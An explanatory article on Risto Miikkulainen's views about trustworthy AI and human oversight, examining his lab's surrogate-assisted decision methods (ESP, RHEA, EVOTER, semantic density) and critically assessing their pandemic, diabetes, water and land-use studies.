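# Risto Miikkulainen on trustworthy AI, human oversight and explainable decisions

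## Miikkulainen's work and the decision systems behind his views

Risto Miikkulainen is a professor of computer science at the University of Texas at Austin and vice president of AI research at Cognizant, an IT services company. Much of his work concerns systems that recommend decisions, such as how much insulin a patient should take or how much chlorine a water utility should add. Since 2019 he has argued publicly about what would justify relying on such systems, and about the benefits and dangers of AI in general. His answers draw heavily on methods from his own laboratory and are hard to judge without knowing how those methods work.

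### Career

Miikkulainen received his doctorate from the University of California, Los Angeles, in 1990 for work on natural language processing with neural networks, and has been a professor at Austin since. In the AIM Research interview *I'd Rather Trust an AI That Knows Its Power*, he says that Babak Hodjat approached him in 2015, wanting to put techniques from Austin to practical use. Miikkulainen joined Hodjat's startup, Sentient, and Cognizant took over the team in 2018. One early application was designing web pages. On Cognizant's recruiting page *From Sci-fi dreams to AI innovator*, he says the resulting pages achieved 45 percent more conversions (visitors who do what the site's owner wants, such as buying something) than pages by professional designers.

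### Evolutionary computation

Evolutionary computation is a family of search methods modelled loosely on natural selection. A program starts with a population of candidate solutions, often random ones, and scores each of them on the task. It keeps the best, discards most of the rest, and makes new candidates by combining parts of two parents (crossover) and making small random changes (mutation). It then scores the new population and repeats the process. The program needs a way to score candidates but no examples of right answers. Gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network, also requires calculating the direction in which to adjust each of the network's weights. When the candidates are themselves neural networks, the method is called neuroevolution. *Effective Reinforcement Learning through Evolutionary Surrogate-Assisted Prescription* (Francon, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2020)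 describes a typical set-up with a population of 100 networks. The top ten carried over to the next generation, and parents were drawn from the top twenty. Each child took its weights at random from one parent or the other, and each weight then had a 10 percent chance of a small random change.

### From prediction to prescription

Many organisations keep records of their decisions and the outcomes. A model trained on such records can forecast, for example, how a given patient will respond to a given drug, but the doctor still has to choose which drug to give. For one patient and three drugs, the doctor could run all three through the model and compare the forecasts. But when doses are continuous, treatments interact and a different patient arrives every few minutes, the doctor needs a policy, meaning a rule that turns any situation into an action.

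Nobody can train that policy the way they trained the forecast. The records show what followed the action someone took, but not which action would have been best, so there are no correct answers to learn from. The policy has to come from search, and searching in the real world would mean trying bad treatments on real patients. The search also needs a definition of a good outcome. Miikkulainen, Greenstein and colleagues (2019) held in *Better Future through AI* that AI can prescribe the decisions that reach a given objective, but only humans can define it.

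Evolutionary Surrogate-assisted Prescription (ESP), which Francon and colleagues, Miikkulainen among them, set out in their 2020 paper, moves the search onto the forecasting model. That model stands in for the world, hence "surrogate". ESP divides a decision problem into context $C$, action $A$ and outcome $O$. Khanna, Francon and Miikkulainen (2024), in *Optimizing the Design of an Artificial Pancreas to Improve Diabetes Management*, give a concrete case with 729 hourly records from one patient with type 1 diabetes:

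- The context is the last five hours of blood glucose, insulin injections, insulin-pump rate and carbohydrates eaten.
- The actions are the next injection, pump rate and carbohydrate intake.
- The outcomes, both to be as small as possible, are the distance of blood glucose from the middle of the healthy range over the next hour and the size of the injection.

The predictor is a model that takes a context and an action and estimates the outcome:

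$$P_d(C, A) = O$$

The model that estimates outcomes can be a neural network, a random forest (many decision trees whose answers the program averages) or any other model that learns from labelled examples. Training minimizes the gap between estimated and recorded outcomes.

The prescriptor is the policy, usually a small neural network:

$$P_s(C) = A$$

Evolution looks for the prescriptor with the highest total of predicted outcomes across all contexts and all outcome measures, counted so that higher is better. Where the measures conflict, it returns a range of prescriptors that strike different trade-offs, known as a Pareto front. The whole procedure is a loop:

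1. Train the predictor on historical records of context, action and outcome.
2. Evolve prescriptors. Each candidate recommends actions for the contexts in the data, the predictor estimates the results, and the estimates become the candidate's score.
3. Apply the best prescriptor in the real world.
4. Record what happens and add it to the training data.
5. Retrain the predictor and repeat until the results are good enough or stop improving.

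The second step reduces the number of real-world trials needed. Miikkulainen's (2026) lecture slides, *Evolving Neural Networks for Decision AI*, describe an earlier indoor farming project in which the team evaluated millions of growth recipes on a surrogate model and planted only hundreds.

### The 2020 experiment

Francon and colleagues first tried ESP on an artificial problem whose right answer they knew. The context was one number between −10 and 10, the action another, and the outcome followed the formula

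$$O = -\left|A - 3\sin\frac{C}{2}\right|$$

so the best action traces a wave, and every unit of distance from the wave costs one point. ESP began with ten random actions. In each round it then trained a predictor on all the data so far, evolved prescriptors against it for 20 generations, and tested the single best one on the real formula, once. For comparison the authors ran the same evolutionary process directly on the formula, without a surrogate, and also ran proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning method that improves one policy gradually by trial and error. Each method had ten independent runs.

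ESP learned the wave's general shape within 50 real trials and matched it almost exactly by 125. Neither of the two methods compared with it was close after 1,000. After a few hundred trials, ESP had a better policy than either of them found in 3,000.

This demonstrates the mechanism convincingly, but the problem suits the method. A small network can easily fit a smooth curve in one variable, while real decisions have far more variables and far noisier records. PPO also ran mostly on default settings. The predictor became accurate only near the actions that the best prescriptors recommended, which was enough for the method to work.

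### Where the method can fail

The predictor supplies every score in the evolutionary step, so an error in it distorts the scores of the policies tested on it. The search compares thousands of candidates and keeps those with the best predicted outcomes, so if the predictor overrates an action that nobody has tried, the winning policies will tend to recommend that action. Francon and colleagues acknowledged the danger of "false optima" and relied on the loop's real-world tests to correct them.

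A predictor that is accurate on average can still be a poor guide to the best decision. A class of functions is PAC learnable ("probably approximately correct") when a manageable number of samples will very probably yield a model that is close to right on most new cases of the same kind. *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews proofs that some functions meet this standard but cannot be optimised well from the same samples. One proof concerns maximum coverage, the task of choosing a fixed number of sets that together contain as many elements as possible. A simple greedy procedure gets at least 63 percent of the best result if it can look up the value of any choice, but no method can guarantee any fixed fraction of it from a manageable number of samples. The samples are enough to estimate the value of almost every choice, but they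 don't reveal the part of the structure that determines the best one.

Qian and colleagues also prove that accuracy only along the path the search takes can be sufficient. Their theorems cover greedy search, local search and gradient descent on well-behaved functions, but not evolved neural networks, so they give no guarantee for ESP. They fit what happened in the 2020 experiment, although each round of that experiment added a new real trial at the point the search had reached.

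The diabetes study had no such trials. Khanna and colleagues trained a predictor once, evolved prescriptors against it, and measured success by the predictor's estimates. The predictor looked excellent on held-out data, with an average error of 0.54 compared with an average deviation of 29. In one run, they kept the recommended actions within the range the patient had recorded. In another, they allowed injections of up to 200 units, although the recorded maximum was 28, and up to 300 grams of carbohydrates in an hour, although the recorded maximum was 112. The predicted results improved further, and they concluded that evolution had found methods "more effective than current practice".

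That conclusion is much too strong. The predictor was a random forest with no data on such doses. Random forests average over past cases, so they cannot continue a trend beyond them. Miikkulainen notes in his slides, about a different project, that they do not extrapolate well. The study's chat interface even gave 292 grams as the carbohydrate intake that would keep glucose steadiest.

The study's prescriptors also recommended eating no carbohydrates at all and running the insulin pump faster, a problem that even a perfect predictor would not have fixed. Khanna and colleagues explain that they scored outcomes over the next hour only, and blood glucose does not fall far in an hour without food. Over a longer period, fasting on extra insulin risks dangerously low blood sugar. They call the strategy creative and expect longer evaluations to produce a different one, which is probably right, but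 the fault here lay in the outcome the researchers chose to score.

Historical records can also mislead the predictor. If doctors gave a drug mostly to their sickest patients, the records will link the drug with bad outcomes even where it helped, and a predictor trained on them may steer every prescriptor away from it. Francon and colleagues describe building the predictor as straightforward once the records exist. That is fair for forecasting, but using the predictor to choose actions assumes that the actions in the data caused the outcomes linked to them.

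Other researchers have worked directly on the extrapolation problem. *Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2025), a review, describes surrogates trained to be pessimistic. Designers search for unfamiliar inputs that the model rates highly, then train it to rate them lower. The 2020 version of ESP has no such safeguard. It relies on fresh data, and its developers suggest attaching confidence estimates to the predictions.

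### Uses since 2020

The laboratory's best-known application recommended government restrictions during the COVID-19 pandemic. Another recommends changes to an area's mix of forest, crops and pasture to cut carbon emissions while altering land use as little as possible.

The most recent tests concern drinking water, where a controller must decide how much chlorine to inject at five points in a pipe network. In the first, reported in *Leveraging Evolutionary Surrogate-Assisted Prescription in Multi-Objective Chlorination Control Systems*, Monsia, Francon and colleagues (2025) entered ESP in a competition and trained it for two of the five goals. Scores for keeping chlorine within bounds barely varied across their final solutions, which they wrote suggested "little, if any learning".

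A year later Monsia, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Chlorination in Water Distribution Systems via Surrogate-assisted Neuroevolution*, returned with a better surrogate, which imitated the state of the pipe network step by step, and brought in the goals gradually during evolution. They report that the evolved controllers outperformed PPO. Their scores on a three-day test scenario, where lower is better throughout, are less clear-cut:

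| Controller | Chlorine out of bounds | Unevenness across network | Abruptness of injections | Cost | Infection risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.114 | 0.195 | 3.658 | 3,637 | 5.160 |
| Evolved with ESP | 0.463 | 5.180 | 6.852 | 484,300 | 3.627 |
| Constant 250 mg/L | 0.840 | 8.915 | – | 1,080,000 | 3.612 |

The evolved controller beat PPO on infection risk but did worse on every other measure. The authors say PPO's training had collapsed into injecting almost nothing, which is cheap and smooth but leaves contamination untreated. Anyone responsible for drinking water would put infection risk first, and by that measure the evolved controller is better. But a constant heavy dose did as well on infection risk, at a little over twice the cost. ESP found a reasonable compromise in a task where PPO, trained on a single combined score, had failed. The test covered only one scenario on one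 simulated network, so it cannot show much more than that.

### Where he has stated his views

Miikkulainen wrote the 2019 paper, now titled *Learning from the Past*, with three Cognizant colleagues, Bret Greenstein, Babak Hodjat and Jerry Smith. He discussed it on 20 April 2020 in the TWIML AI podcast episode *The Evolution of Evolutionary Algorithms with Risto Miikkulainen*, when he was Cognizant's associate vice president of evolutionary AI. In April 2021 he had a long conversation on the Lex Fridman Podcast that covered whether AI would learn to lie to humans.

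Miikkulainen's longest discussion of responsible AI in his own voice is the AIM Research interview, which Cognizant AI Lab's *Evolutionary AI Media*, the laboratory's list of its appearances, dates to 3 October 2024. Cognizant AI Lab's *Research update* (2025), one of the laboratory updates he signs, was published that June and lists four more podcasts: the Hidden Layers episode *Evolving Minds*, a Gen Z Diplomat episode on the role of evolutionary methods in the future of AI, one from Raion on who controls AI, and one with Hrvoje Kukina that touches on alignment, the problem of making an AI system's behaviour and aims match what people want. In 2026 he talked to Craig Smith for Eye on A.I.'s *Why the Future of AI Isn't Just Bigger Models*, which Play Podcasts' *Eye On A.I* dates to 2 June.

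In all of these he speaks both as a scientist and as an officer of a company that sells decision systems. ESP was part of Cognizant's LEAF platform when the 2020 paper appeared, and Cognizant's *Driving Research and Innovation in Decision AI* lists the company's current platform, Neuro AI, among the products of the laboratory's research. His May 2026 update, Cognizant AI Lab's *Latest AI Research & Innovations* (2026), announces a patent on improving prescriptors and counts 65 US patents in all. Cognizant stands to gain when customers trust such systems, and Cognizant employees co-wrote the 2020 paper, the diabetes study and both papers on water.

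## What people decide and what the AI proposes

Miikkulainen answers worries about such systems by saying that people set the goals and the AI looks for ways to reach them. "Humans are still in charge," he said in January 2021 in IEEE Spectrum's *Can Computer Models Select the Best Public Health Interventions for COVID-19?*, adding that the AI gives decision-makers the best alternatives to choose from. He and his colleagues had described the same division of work in 2019, when they expected AI to eventually run business operations and optimise government policy. They wrote that human decision-making would be "empowered" and not replaced. People would first decide what kind of society they want to live in, then derive objectives from that, such as more growth, less environmental damage and more equal access, and direct AI to find ways of meeting them.

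The 2019 paper also predicted a political benefit. It said that special interests, inertia and personal agendas obscured decisions at the time, and that AI would provide tools to bypass them. In his January 2026 lecture slides, Miikkulainen still describes decisions made with such tools as "free of human biases and agendas".

### Three jobs for a person

The phrase "human in the loop" can cover three different jobs:

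- **Setting objectives:** deciding which outcomes count and how to measure them.
- **Choosing among options:** picking one of several policies that the system has found, each a different compromise.
- **Approving or editing:** accepting, changing or rejecting a recommendation before it takes effect.

A person can do one of these jobs without doing the others. In the diabetes study, the prescriptors recommended fasting because the researchers had scored results only over the next hour. A doctor who had to approve each recommendation could have rejected it, but could not have corrected the objective that produced it.

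Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025) draw related distinctions in *AI and Human Oversight*. In their terms, a "human-in-command" keeps ultimate authority over a system and its objectives, a "human-in-the-loop" guides or corrects its outputs as it works, and a "human-on-the-loop" monitors a largely independent system and steps in when something goes wrong. They have no separate term for choosing from a set of options, which Miikkulainen's decision tools depend on.

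### The Pareto front

When objectives conflict, no single policy is best, but some policies are plainly worse than others. One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. Take two policies with costs $c_1$ and $c_2$ and predicted infections $a_1$ and $a_2$, all of which should be low. Meyerson, Francon and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking the Potential of Global Human Expertise*, compare COVID-19 policies by this rule. Policy 1 dominates policy 2 if

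$$c_1 \le c_2, \quad a_1 \le a_2 \quad \text{and} \quad (c_1, a_1) \ne (c_2, a_2)$$

The last condition rules out a tie on both measures. The Pareto front is the set of policies that no other policy dominates.

In an invented example, a health official has five policies, each with a forecast of weekly infections and a score for how restrictive it is.

| Policy | Infections | Restrictions | Result |
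|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 18 | On the front |
| B | 2,500 | 10 | On the front |
| C | 3,000 | 12 | Dominated by B |
| D | 6,000 | 4 | On the front |
| E | 9,000 | 4 | Dominated by D |

A program can remove C and E without knowing the official's values, because nobody who cares only about these two numbers would prefer either one. Choosing among A, B and D requires a value judgement. Moving from A to B lifts eight points of restrictions and adds 1,500 infections, or about 190 per point. Moving from B to D lifts six more points and adds another 3,500 infections, or about 580 per point. An official who would accept 100 extra infections per point should choose A, one who would accept 400 should choose B, and one who would accept 700 should choose D.

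If the developers had merged the two measures into one score, they would have had to decide how much of one to trade for the other, and the official would have seen only the best-scoring option. This is the best reason for showing several options. Meyerson and colleagues, including Miikkulainen, add the practical reason that most governments want a policy between the strictest and the loosest, and that the right compromise depends on their political, social and economic situation.

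Miikkulainen has also asked for alternatives as a guard against wrong answers. Speaking to AIM Research about language models that invent facts, he said that models need to estimate their own confidence and "give alternatives". The options on a Pareto front don't provide this protection, because they all depend on the same predictor and can all be wrong if it is.

### The COVID-19 work

Miikkulainen, Francon and colleagues (2020), in *From Prediction to Prescription*, used ESP to search for government responses to the pandemic. They took daily case counts from a University of Oxford dataset, along with eight kinds of restriction, including school and workplace closures, limits on gatherings and travel controls. Each restriction had a level from 0 (no measure) to a maximum of 2, 3 or 4.

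Their predictor was a neural network that estimated the next day's growth in cases from the previous 21 days. The program then fed each estimate back in, day by day, to look 180 days ahead. The estimated growth factor was

$$\hat{R} = (1 - g(A))\,h(r)$$

Here $h(r)$ is how fast the disease would spread by itself, judging by recent growth $r$, and $g(A)$ is the fraction by which the restrictions $A$ slow it. The researchers constrained $g$ so that tightening a restriction could never make it less effective. They tested the forecasts on two weeks of May 2020 in the 20 countries with the most cases. The predicted totals were off by 42 percent on average, compared with 64 percent for linear regression, the best of the simpler methods. The researchers found the data-driven approach surprisingly accurate, but a 42 percent error over two weeks is a weak basis for a six-month plan.

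They then evolved 250 small networks for 110 generations, which took about 72 hours on one machine. The two objectives were the predicted number of new cases and the sum of the restriction levels, a stand-in for economic cost. Both were averages over 180 days and the 20 countries with the most deaths.

A public web demo let users pick a country, move a slider through 20 policies from "fewest cases" to "fewest restrictions", and see the recommended measures and the predicted cases with an uncertainty band. For Italy on 18 May 2020, the policy at one end imposed every restriction at full strength, while the policy at the other end lifted them all at once and predicted cases rose steeply. One policy in the middle lifted most measures but kept schools and workplaces closed, and predicted cases fell almost as fast as under the strictest policy. Schools and workplaces also stood out in Brazil,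 Iran and the United States. Some policies switched restrictions on and off from week to week.

The slider did not necessarily show an Italian official the best trade-offs for Italy. Evolution had selected policies for their average results across 20 countries, and a policy on the front for the average can be dominated in a particular country. The researchers called the system a proof of concept and warned that the data could not yet support specific recommendations for a given country. When they ran the model on past data, it predicted far fewer cases for Italy under its March 2020 lockdown than Italy actually had.

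Users of the 2020 demo could choose a policy but not edit it. Miikkulainen and colleagues planned a "scratchpad" for editing policies, because an official may know, for example, that a measure can't be enforced locally. Users might find a better plan, or convince themselves that none exists, by making changes and watching the forecast. The version shown in Miikkulainen's 2026 slides has this feature. A user can start from the AI's plan, the current measures, the strictest measures or none at all, and then make changes such as loosening the school restrictions and adding masks and testing.

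The team updated the demo daily until December 2022. Miikkulainen lists several findings that he says often came two weeks ahead of events, including one about the Delta surge in India in March 2021. He says the demo missed the omicron surge of December 2021, which "happened everywhere at once". That makes sense, since the method relied on learning from places the virus had reached earlier. The model's advice focused on restricting schools and workplaces in May 2020, but by September it focused on limiting gatherings and travel while opening schools.

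### Starting from human policies

The demo led to the XPRIZE Pandemic Response Challenge, a competition Cognizant ran with the XPRIZE foundation. In it, 102 teams from 23 countries submitted 169 prescriptors, covering 12 kinds of intervention in 235 countries and regions. Some teams used epidemiological models, and others used simple decision rules or machine learning. Meyerson and colleagues asked whether evolution could combine these policies into better ones. They call their method RHEA, for "Realizing Human Expertise through AI".

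An artificial example shows how that could work. In one situation, an expert recommends interventions 1 and 2, which earns one point. In a similar situation, another expert recommends 3, 4 and 5, which also earns one point. Using all five in the first situation earns two points, and adding a sixth that neither expert proposed earns three. In the second situation, using all six earns four points, and dropping number 5, which is now redundant, earns five. Most other combinations earn nothing, so a search that starts from random policies has little to guide it. RHEA found the whole Pareto front in every trial, while evolution without the experts' policies often failed to, even with only ten interventions available. The researchers designed the problem to reward recombination, so it illustrates the mechanism but is little evidence of how often real policies combine this well.

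For the pandemic data, they trained a separate neural network to imitate each of the 169 submissions. These copies replaced most of the 200 random networks that evolution would normally start with. After 100 generations, in ten separate runs, the new policies dominated about 75 percent of the copies' Pareto front and did better than policies evolved from scratch. Some submissions that had scored poorly in the competition contributed a great deal to the final front.

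Miikkulainen presented this in a July post for Cognizant (2025) as evidence that AI can build on diverse human insight and go beyond mimicking experts. People also supply the ideas from which the search starts, which is a more substantial contribution than approving a finished plan. The method can trace how much each team's policy contributed.

The 75 percent figure, though, comes from a comparison with the imitations rather than the originals, and the two sets' rankings on each objective had a correlation of only about 0.7. The same predictor guided the evolution and scored the results, so policies that benefited from its errors would have scored well both during evolution and in the final results.

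Meyerson and colleagues also estimate that decision-makers would choose a RHEA policy nearly 100 percent of the time. They did not have decision-makers choose between policies, but took the strictness of real governments' policies and calculated which method offered the nearest point on the combined front. They acknowledge that they have not yet run hands-on user studies.

### Fitting the tool to the person deciding

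An AI's proposals are useful only to people who can carry them out. In the AIM Research interview, Miikkulainen said that developers must understand what decision-makers struggle with and what power they have to change it, and build for that level. He criticised early "AI for good" projects as too high-level because they used United Nations data on whole states and did not reach "who's actually irrigating the crops".

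The pandemic competition met this standard fairly well, since governments have immediate daily control over its 12 interventions. The laboratory's land-use tool meets it less well, because each recommendation covers a grid cell a quarter of a degree on each side, about 28 kilometres at the equator. UT Austin's *With Evolutionary AI, Scientists Find Hidden Keys for Better Land Use* presents it as a tool for decision-makers such as legislators, who could explore the effects of incentives like tax credits. But a legislator who offers a tax credit doesn't control land use across the whole cell, and neither does a farmer, who can replant only one farm. Cognizant concedes that the work uses global-scale data and simplified assumptions, and that practical planning would need regional data and advice from planners.

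### Who sets the objectives

Humans defined the objectives in all of these projects, as Miikkulainen says they must, but those humans were mostly the researchers. An official using the COVID-19 demo could decide how to trade cases against restrictions, but not what counted as a restriction or how much each one added to the score. Closing every school added three points, the same as restricting gatherings of 11 to 100 people. The demo did not count lost schooling separately.

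The competition improved on this by letting prescriptors take the relative costs of interventions as an input. But in the RHEA experiments, Meyerson and colleagues gave every intervention the same weight, which they call an unbiased way to demonstrate the technology. Equal weights still reflect a judgement about what matters, probably one that no government would make. The authors agree that real use would require costs calibrated to each place.

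Tomsett, Preece and colleagues (2020), in *Rapid Trust Calibration through Interpretable and Uncertainty-Aware AI*, describe how developers train AI on narrow objectives they can state mathematically, and people then use the output for decisions that involve goals missing from those objectives. The land-use project shows how hard it is to close this gap. "You can obviously destroy everything and plant forests," said Daniel Young, one of its researchers, but that would mean losing rare habitats, food and cities. The team's second objective, keeping the amount of change small, prevents this extreme case but doesn't separately measure habitat or food.

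Designers also decide which actions the AI can propose at all. In the 2020 study, the prescriptors came up with alternating closures, but Miikkulainen and colleagues point out that this was the only creative solution available. Better ventilation, masks and outdoor classes were not among the options.

Miikkulainen could reply that all of this can change. Meyerson and colleagues suggest adding fairness as an objective where its effects can be measured, and letting an oversight committee examine each measure before anyone optimises it. That answers much of the objection, but as objectives are added, fewer policies dominate one another, so the official must choose from a longer list.

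The reply does not justify the phrase "free of human biases and agendas". In *Neuroevolution*, Miikkulainen sums up the COVID-19 work as "Not just what will happen, but what we should do about it". The "should" holds only for someone who accepts the objectives, and people with agendas will want a say in what those objectives are.

### Relying too much on the advice

Keeping a person in charge also assumes that the person will overrule the system when it is wrong. In MIT Sloan Management Review's *In AI We Trust — Too Much?*, a technology researcher and college dean describes evacuation experiments from around 2011 that cast doubt on this. The researcher's team set off fire alarms, filled hallways with smoke and had a robot lead people away from the exit. People repeatedly followed the robot, even though they could see the exit signs and it had already led some of them to a wrong room. The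 team concluded that people over-trust technology because they believe it works most of the time.

An official comparing policies has far more time than someone in a smoky corridor, and a slider with 20 positions offers more than one option. The experiment is therefore better evidence against relying on people to approve a single recommendation than against asking them to choose among several. But people in the experiment also had an alternative, and seeing the exit signs was not enough to make them use it. Officials may compare the options carefully and never question the forecasts behind them. They cannot use the scratchpad to detect a bad forecast either, because the same predictor evaluates their changes.

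Kandikatla and Radeljić cite Green's 2022 argument that people cannot perform the oversight policies expect of them, and that such policies end up legitimising faulty government algorithms. Green wanted institutions to take over as the main check. Kandikatla and Radeljić also warn of a "moral crumple zone", in which the person nearby takes the blame for a failure the system caused.

Miikkulainen and his co-authors partly answer this. Meyerson and colleagues write that technical safeguards cannot settle every ethical problem and that such systems belong inside existing democratic processes, with outside oversight. In the platform they propose, a decision-maker defines the problem, experts publish models and moderators supervise what the experts contribute. The public can try the models, flag problems and suggest different objectives, and the decision-maker must explain the final choice. This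 is much closer to what Green wanted than having a single official approve the AI's proposals, but they have not tested the platform on actual decisions.

But Miikkulainen also told IEEE Spectrum that in the future people may consider it "irresponsible not to use AI for making these policies". If they do, an official could still overrule the system, but would have to defend that decision in a way that an official who followed the system would not.

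## Explanations and confidence estimates as grounds for trust

Miikkulainen has argued since 2019 that whether an AI system deserves trust matters more than why it made a recommendation. He and his colleagues called this property trustability and described it as a generalisation of explainability. An explanation is one ground for trusting a decision, and they thought there could be others.

### Trust without an explanation

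They noted that much useful AI relies on statistical inference, which can be opaque. A neural network's output depends on all its weights together, and their combined effect can't be described in a short sentence. Allowing only systems with simple verbal explanations would therefore exclude much useful AI. They instead proposed "standards of trust", which are ways to certify that an AI is fair, safe and able to detect its own limits, whether or not anyone can explain its behaviour.

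Doctors similarly prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain, because they knew from experience that it did.

Kott, Galaitsi and colleagues (2020), in *Cybertrust*, made a similar case independently. They warned that demanding explanations could restrict AI to strategies people can follow, even though some game-playing programs win because they depart from human strategies. They proposed showing users how confident the system is and letting them test it by changing the inputs. For example, someone using a car-buying adviser could vary the income and family size and check whether the recommendations change sensibly.

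The weak point in the 2019 proposal is that it doesn't name a certifier. It groups trust standards with the technical standards that let AI systems work together. Companies can often agree on technical standards among themselves, but a fairness certificate from the company selling the system would be worth much less. Miikkulainen later told AIM Research that some regulation is needed, with checks and metrics for the effects of AI, and that models should be open so that scientists anywhere can examine them for bias and potential harm. Outside scientists would be more credible certifiers than the seller, though he added that few large models are fully open and that running them is expensive.

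A certificate can also go out of date, because ESP retrains its predictor as new results come in and may soon replace the certified version. A pill, by contrast, stays the same after a drug regulator approves it.

Even a perfect certificate describes only how a system performs over many cases, but a patient who is refused a treatment wants to know about their own. Given a reason, the patient could point out a wrong diagnosis in the records or find out what would change the decision, and a low error rate doesn't help with either. The 2019 argument is therefore strong for dosing chlorine, where the decision isn't about any particular person, and much weaker for decisions about individuals, who have a claim to reasons even from a reliable system.

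### EVOTER's readable rules

Miikkulainen's group also builds systems that people can read. Shahrzad, Hodjat and Miikkulainen (2022), in *EVOTER*, argued for models that are transparent from the start, because explanations extracted from an opaque model afterwards are not always accurate or complete. Their method evolves sets of if-then rules. Each rule has one or more conditions and an action that follows when all of them hold, and a default action applies when no rule matches. A condition can compare a measurement with a fixed number or with another measurement, and can include multipliers, powers and time lags.

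In one standard test, a controller pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it. EVOTER found a solution with one rule and a default. With $v$ for the cart's velocity and $\theta$ for the pole's angle, the controller pushes left if

$$0.11\,v^3 < 0.87\,\theta$$

and right otherwise. When the researchers evolved the rules on a surrogate model instead of the task itself, they got the same comparison with different constants.

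A harder example is a set of six rules and a default for choosing medication for hospital patients with diabetes. Most of the inputs are 1 if something is true of the patient and 0 if it isn't. One condition for prescribing insulin, in rule 6, is

$$0.18 \times \text{gender} \ge 0.38 \times \text{Asian}$$

For an Asian patient the right side is 0.38 and the left side is at most 0.18, so the condition fails and amounts to "not Asian". Shahrzad and colleagues considered race medically relevant here, but used the rule to show how a reader could spot a bias and edit it out. This is an advantage over a neural network, which would spread the same dependence across many weights.

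They also published a plain-English version by a domain expert, who judged the rules a meaningful treatment policy. Working through the printed conditions with values of 0 and 1 shows that the translation is often wrong:

| Rule | Printed condition | When it is true | Published English |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2: glyburide | Age 60–70 ≥ 1.2 × age 10–20 | Any age except 10 to 20 | Any age except 60 to 70 |
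| 4: pioglitazone | Sent by court ≥ 1.045 × circulatory diagnosis | No circulatory diagnosis | Circulatory diagnosis |
| 5: tolazamide | Age 80–90 ≥ 2.29 × newborn admission | Not a newborn admission | Newborn admission |
| 6: insulin (last condition) | 0.03 × Hispanic ≤ 0.76 × emergency | Not Hispanic, or an emergency admission | Emergency admission |

The last row is the most troubling because its condition excludes only Hispanic patients who did not come in through the emergency room. The rule therefore contains a second ethnic condition that the translation doesn't show. Nearly every adult also meets the conditions of both rule 2 and rule 5. The program uses coefficients attached to the actions to choose between matching rules, but the printed set has none, so a reader can't tell which drug a given patient would get.

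People can misread even readable rules. But the researchers printed the rules, so anyone can find these mistakes with pencil and paper, which nobody could do with a network's weights.

The rules performed nearly as well as neural networks. In a heart-failure task, the best rule sets had a predicted death rate of 10.8 percent and the best networks 10.7 percent, averaged over ten runs, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.76). This result has little bearing on medicine, since the two "interventions" were ejection fraction and serum creatinine, measurements of heart and kidney function that a doctor can't simply prescribe. In the diabetes task, the networks did better on both readmissions (p = 0.0012) and discharge outcomes (p = 0.0327). Shahrzad and colleagues called the difference "barely significant", which is fair only for discharge outcomes. All of these scores came from predictors,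 including the most striking result, a rule set expected to send 99 percent of patients home without readmission.

EVOTER was far more compact than other transparent methods. It recognised human activities from phone sensors with 96 percent accuracy using 35 conditions, while a random forest reached 97 percent with 41 million decision points.

So the premise that useful AI has to be opaque is often false for data in tables with familiar columns. Shahrzad and colleagues still consider deep learning the preferred choice for many problems with text, images and sound. The 2019 argument is stronger for those problems, where trust depends largely on whether a system can indicate when it is likely to be wrong.

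### Confidence in a forecast

The laboratory first worked on this problem for predictors. Its residual-based method leaves the trained predictor unchanged and fits a second statistical model to the predictor's residuals, the gaps between its forecasts and the recorded outcomes. For a new case, the second model estimates the likely error, which is used to correct the forecast and put a range around it. The range should widen for cases unlike any in the records, such as the 200-unit insulin doses in the diabetes study, as a sign that the user shouldn't rely on the forecast. It won't show that the records are misleading.

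The method needs numerical outcomes to compare with the forecasts, but a language model's answers are free text, and two answers can mean the same thing without sharing any words.

### Semantic density

Qiu and Miikkulainen, in *Semantic Density*, presented a confidence score for such answers at the 2024 NeurIPS conference on machine learning. An earlier method, semantic entropy, groups sampled answers by meaning and gives one uncertainty score for the whole question. Semantic density scores each answer separately and allows for degrees of similarity. It has four steps:

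1. Sample several different answers to the same question from the language model, and record how probable the model made each one. The experiments used ten.
2. Compare the answer to be scored with each sampled answer. A smaller language model estimates the probabilities that the two are equivalent, unrelated or contradictory.
3. Turn each comparison into a similarity between 0 and 1. Certain equivalence counts as 1, unrelated answers as ½ and certain contradiction as 0.
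4. Average the similarities, giving more weight to the more probable answers.

For an answer $y^*$ and $M$ sampled answers, the score is

$$SD(y^*) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{M} w_i K_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{M} w_i}, \qquad K_i = 1 - c_i - \tfrac{1}{2}n_i$$

Here $c_i$ is the probability that $y^*$ contradicts sampled answer $i$, and $n_i$ is the probability that the two are unrelated. The weight $w_i$ is the model's probability for answer $i$, adjusted so that long answers don't get lower weights just for being long.

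In an invented example, someone asks a model for the capital of Australia and samples three answers:

| Sampled answer | Weight | Similarity to "Canberra" | Similarity to "Sydney" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| It is Canberra | 0.3 | 0.98 | 0.05 |
| Sydney | 0.2 | 0.05 | 1.00 |

"Canberra" scores 0.5 × 1.00 + 0.3 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.05, or about 0.80. "Sydney" scores 0.24. An application could warn the user about any answer that scores below a threshold, such as 0.6.

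Qiu and Miikkulainen compared the score with six other methods on seven open models and four sets of questions. They measured how often a randomly chosen correct answer scored higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, a figure known as AUROC. Random scores would give 0.5, and perfect separation of correct from incorrect answers would give 1. The table gives the AUROC for semantic density, with the best competing method in brackets.

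| Model | CoQA | TriviaQA | SciQ | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 0.783 (0.734) | 0.848 (0.824) | 0.757 (0.727) | 0.689 (0.686) |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.783 (0.721) | 0.829 (0.787) | 0.746 (0.713) | 0.676 (0.691) |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.738 (0.795) | 0.866 (0.834) | 0.780 (0.731) | 0.710 (0.706) |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.789 (0.729) | 0.828 (0.828) | 0.771 (0.724) | 0.723 (0.714) |
| Mistral-7B | 0.788 (0.737) | 0.866 (0.828) | 0.771 (0.736) | 0.680 (0.676) |
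| Mixtral-8x7B | 0.786 (0.728) | 0.846 (0.797) | 0.773 (0.726) | 0.729 (0.720) |
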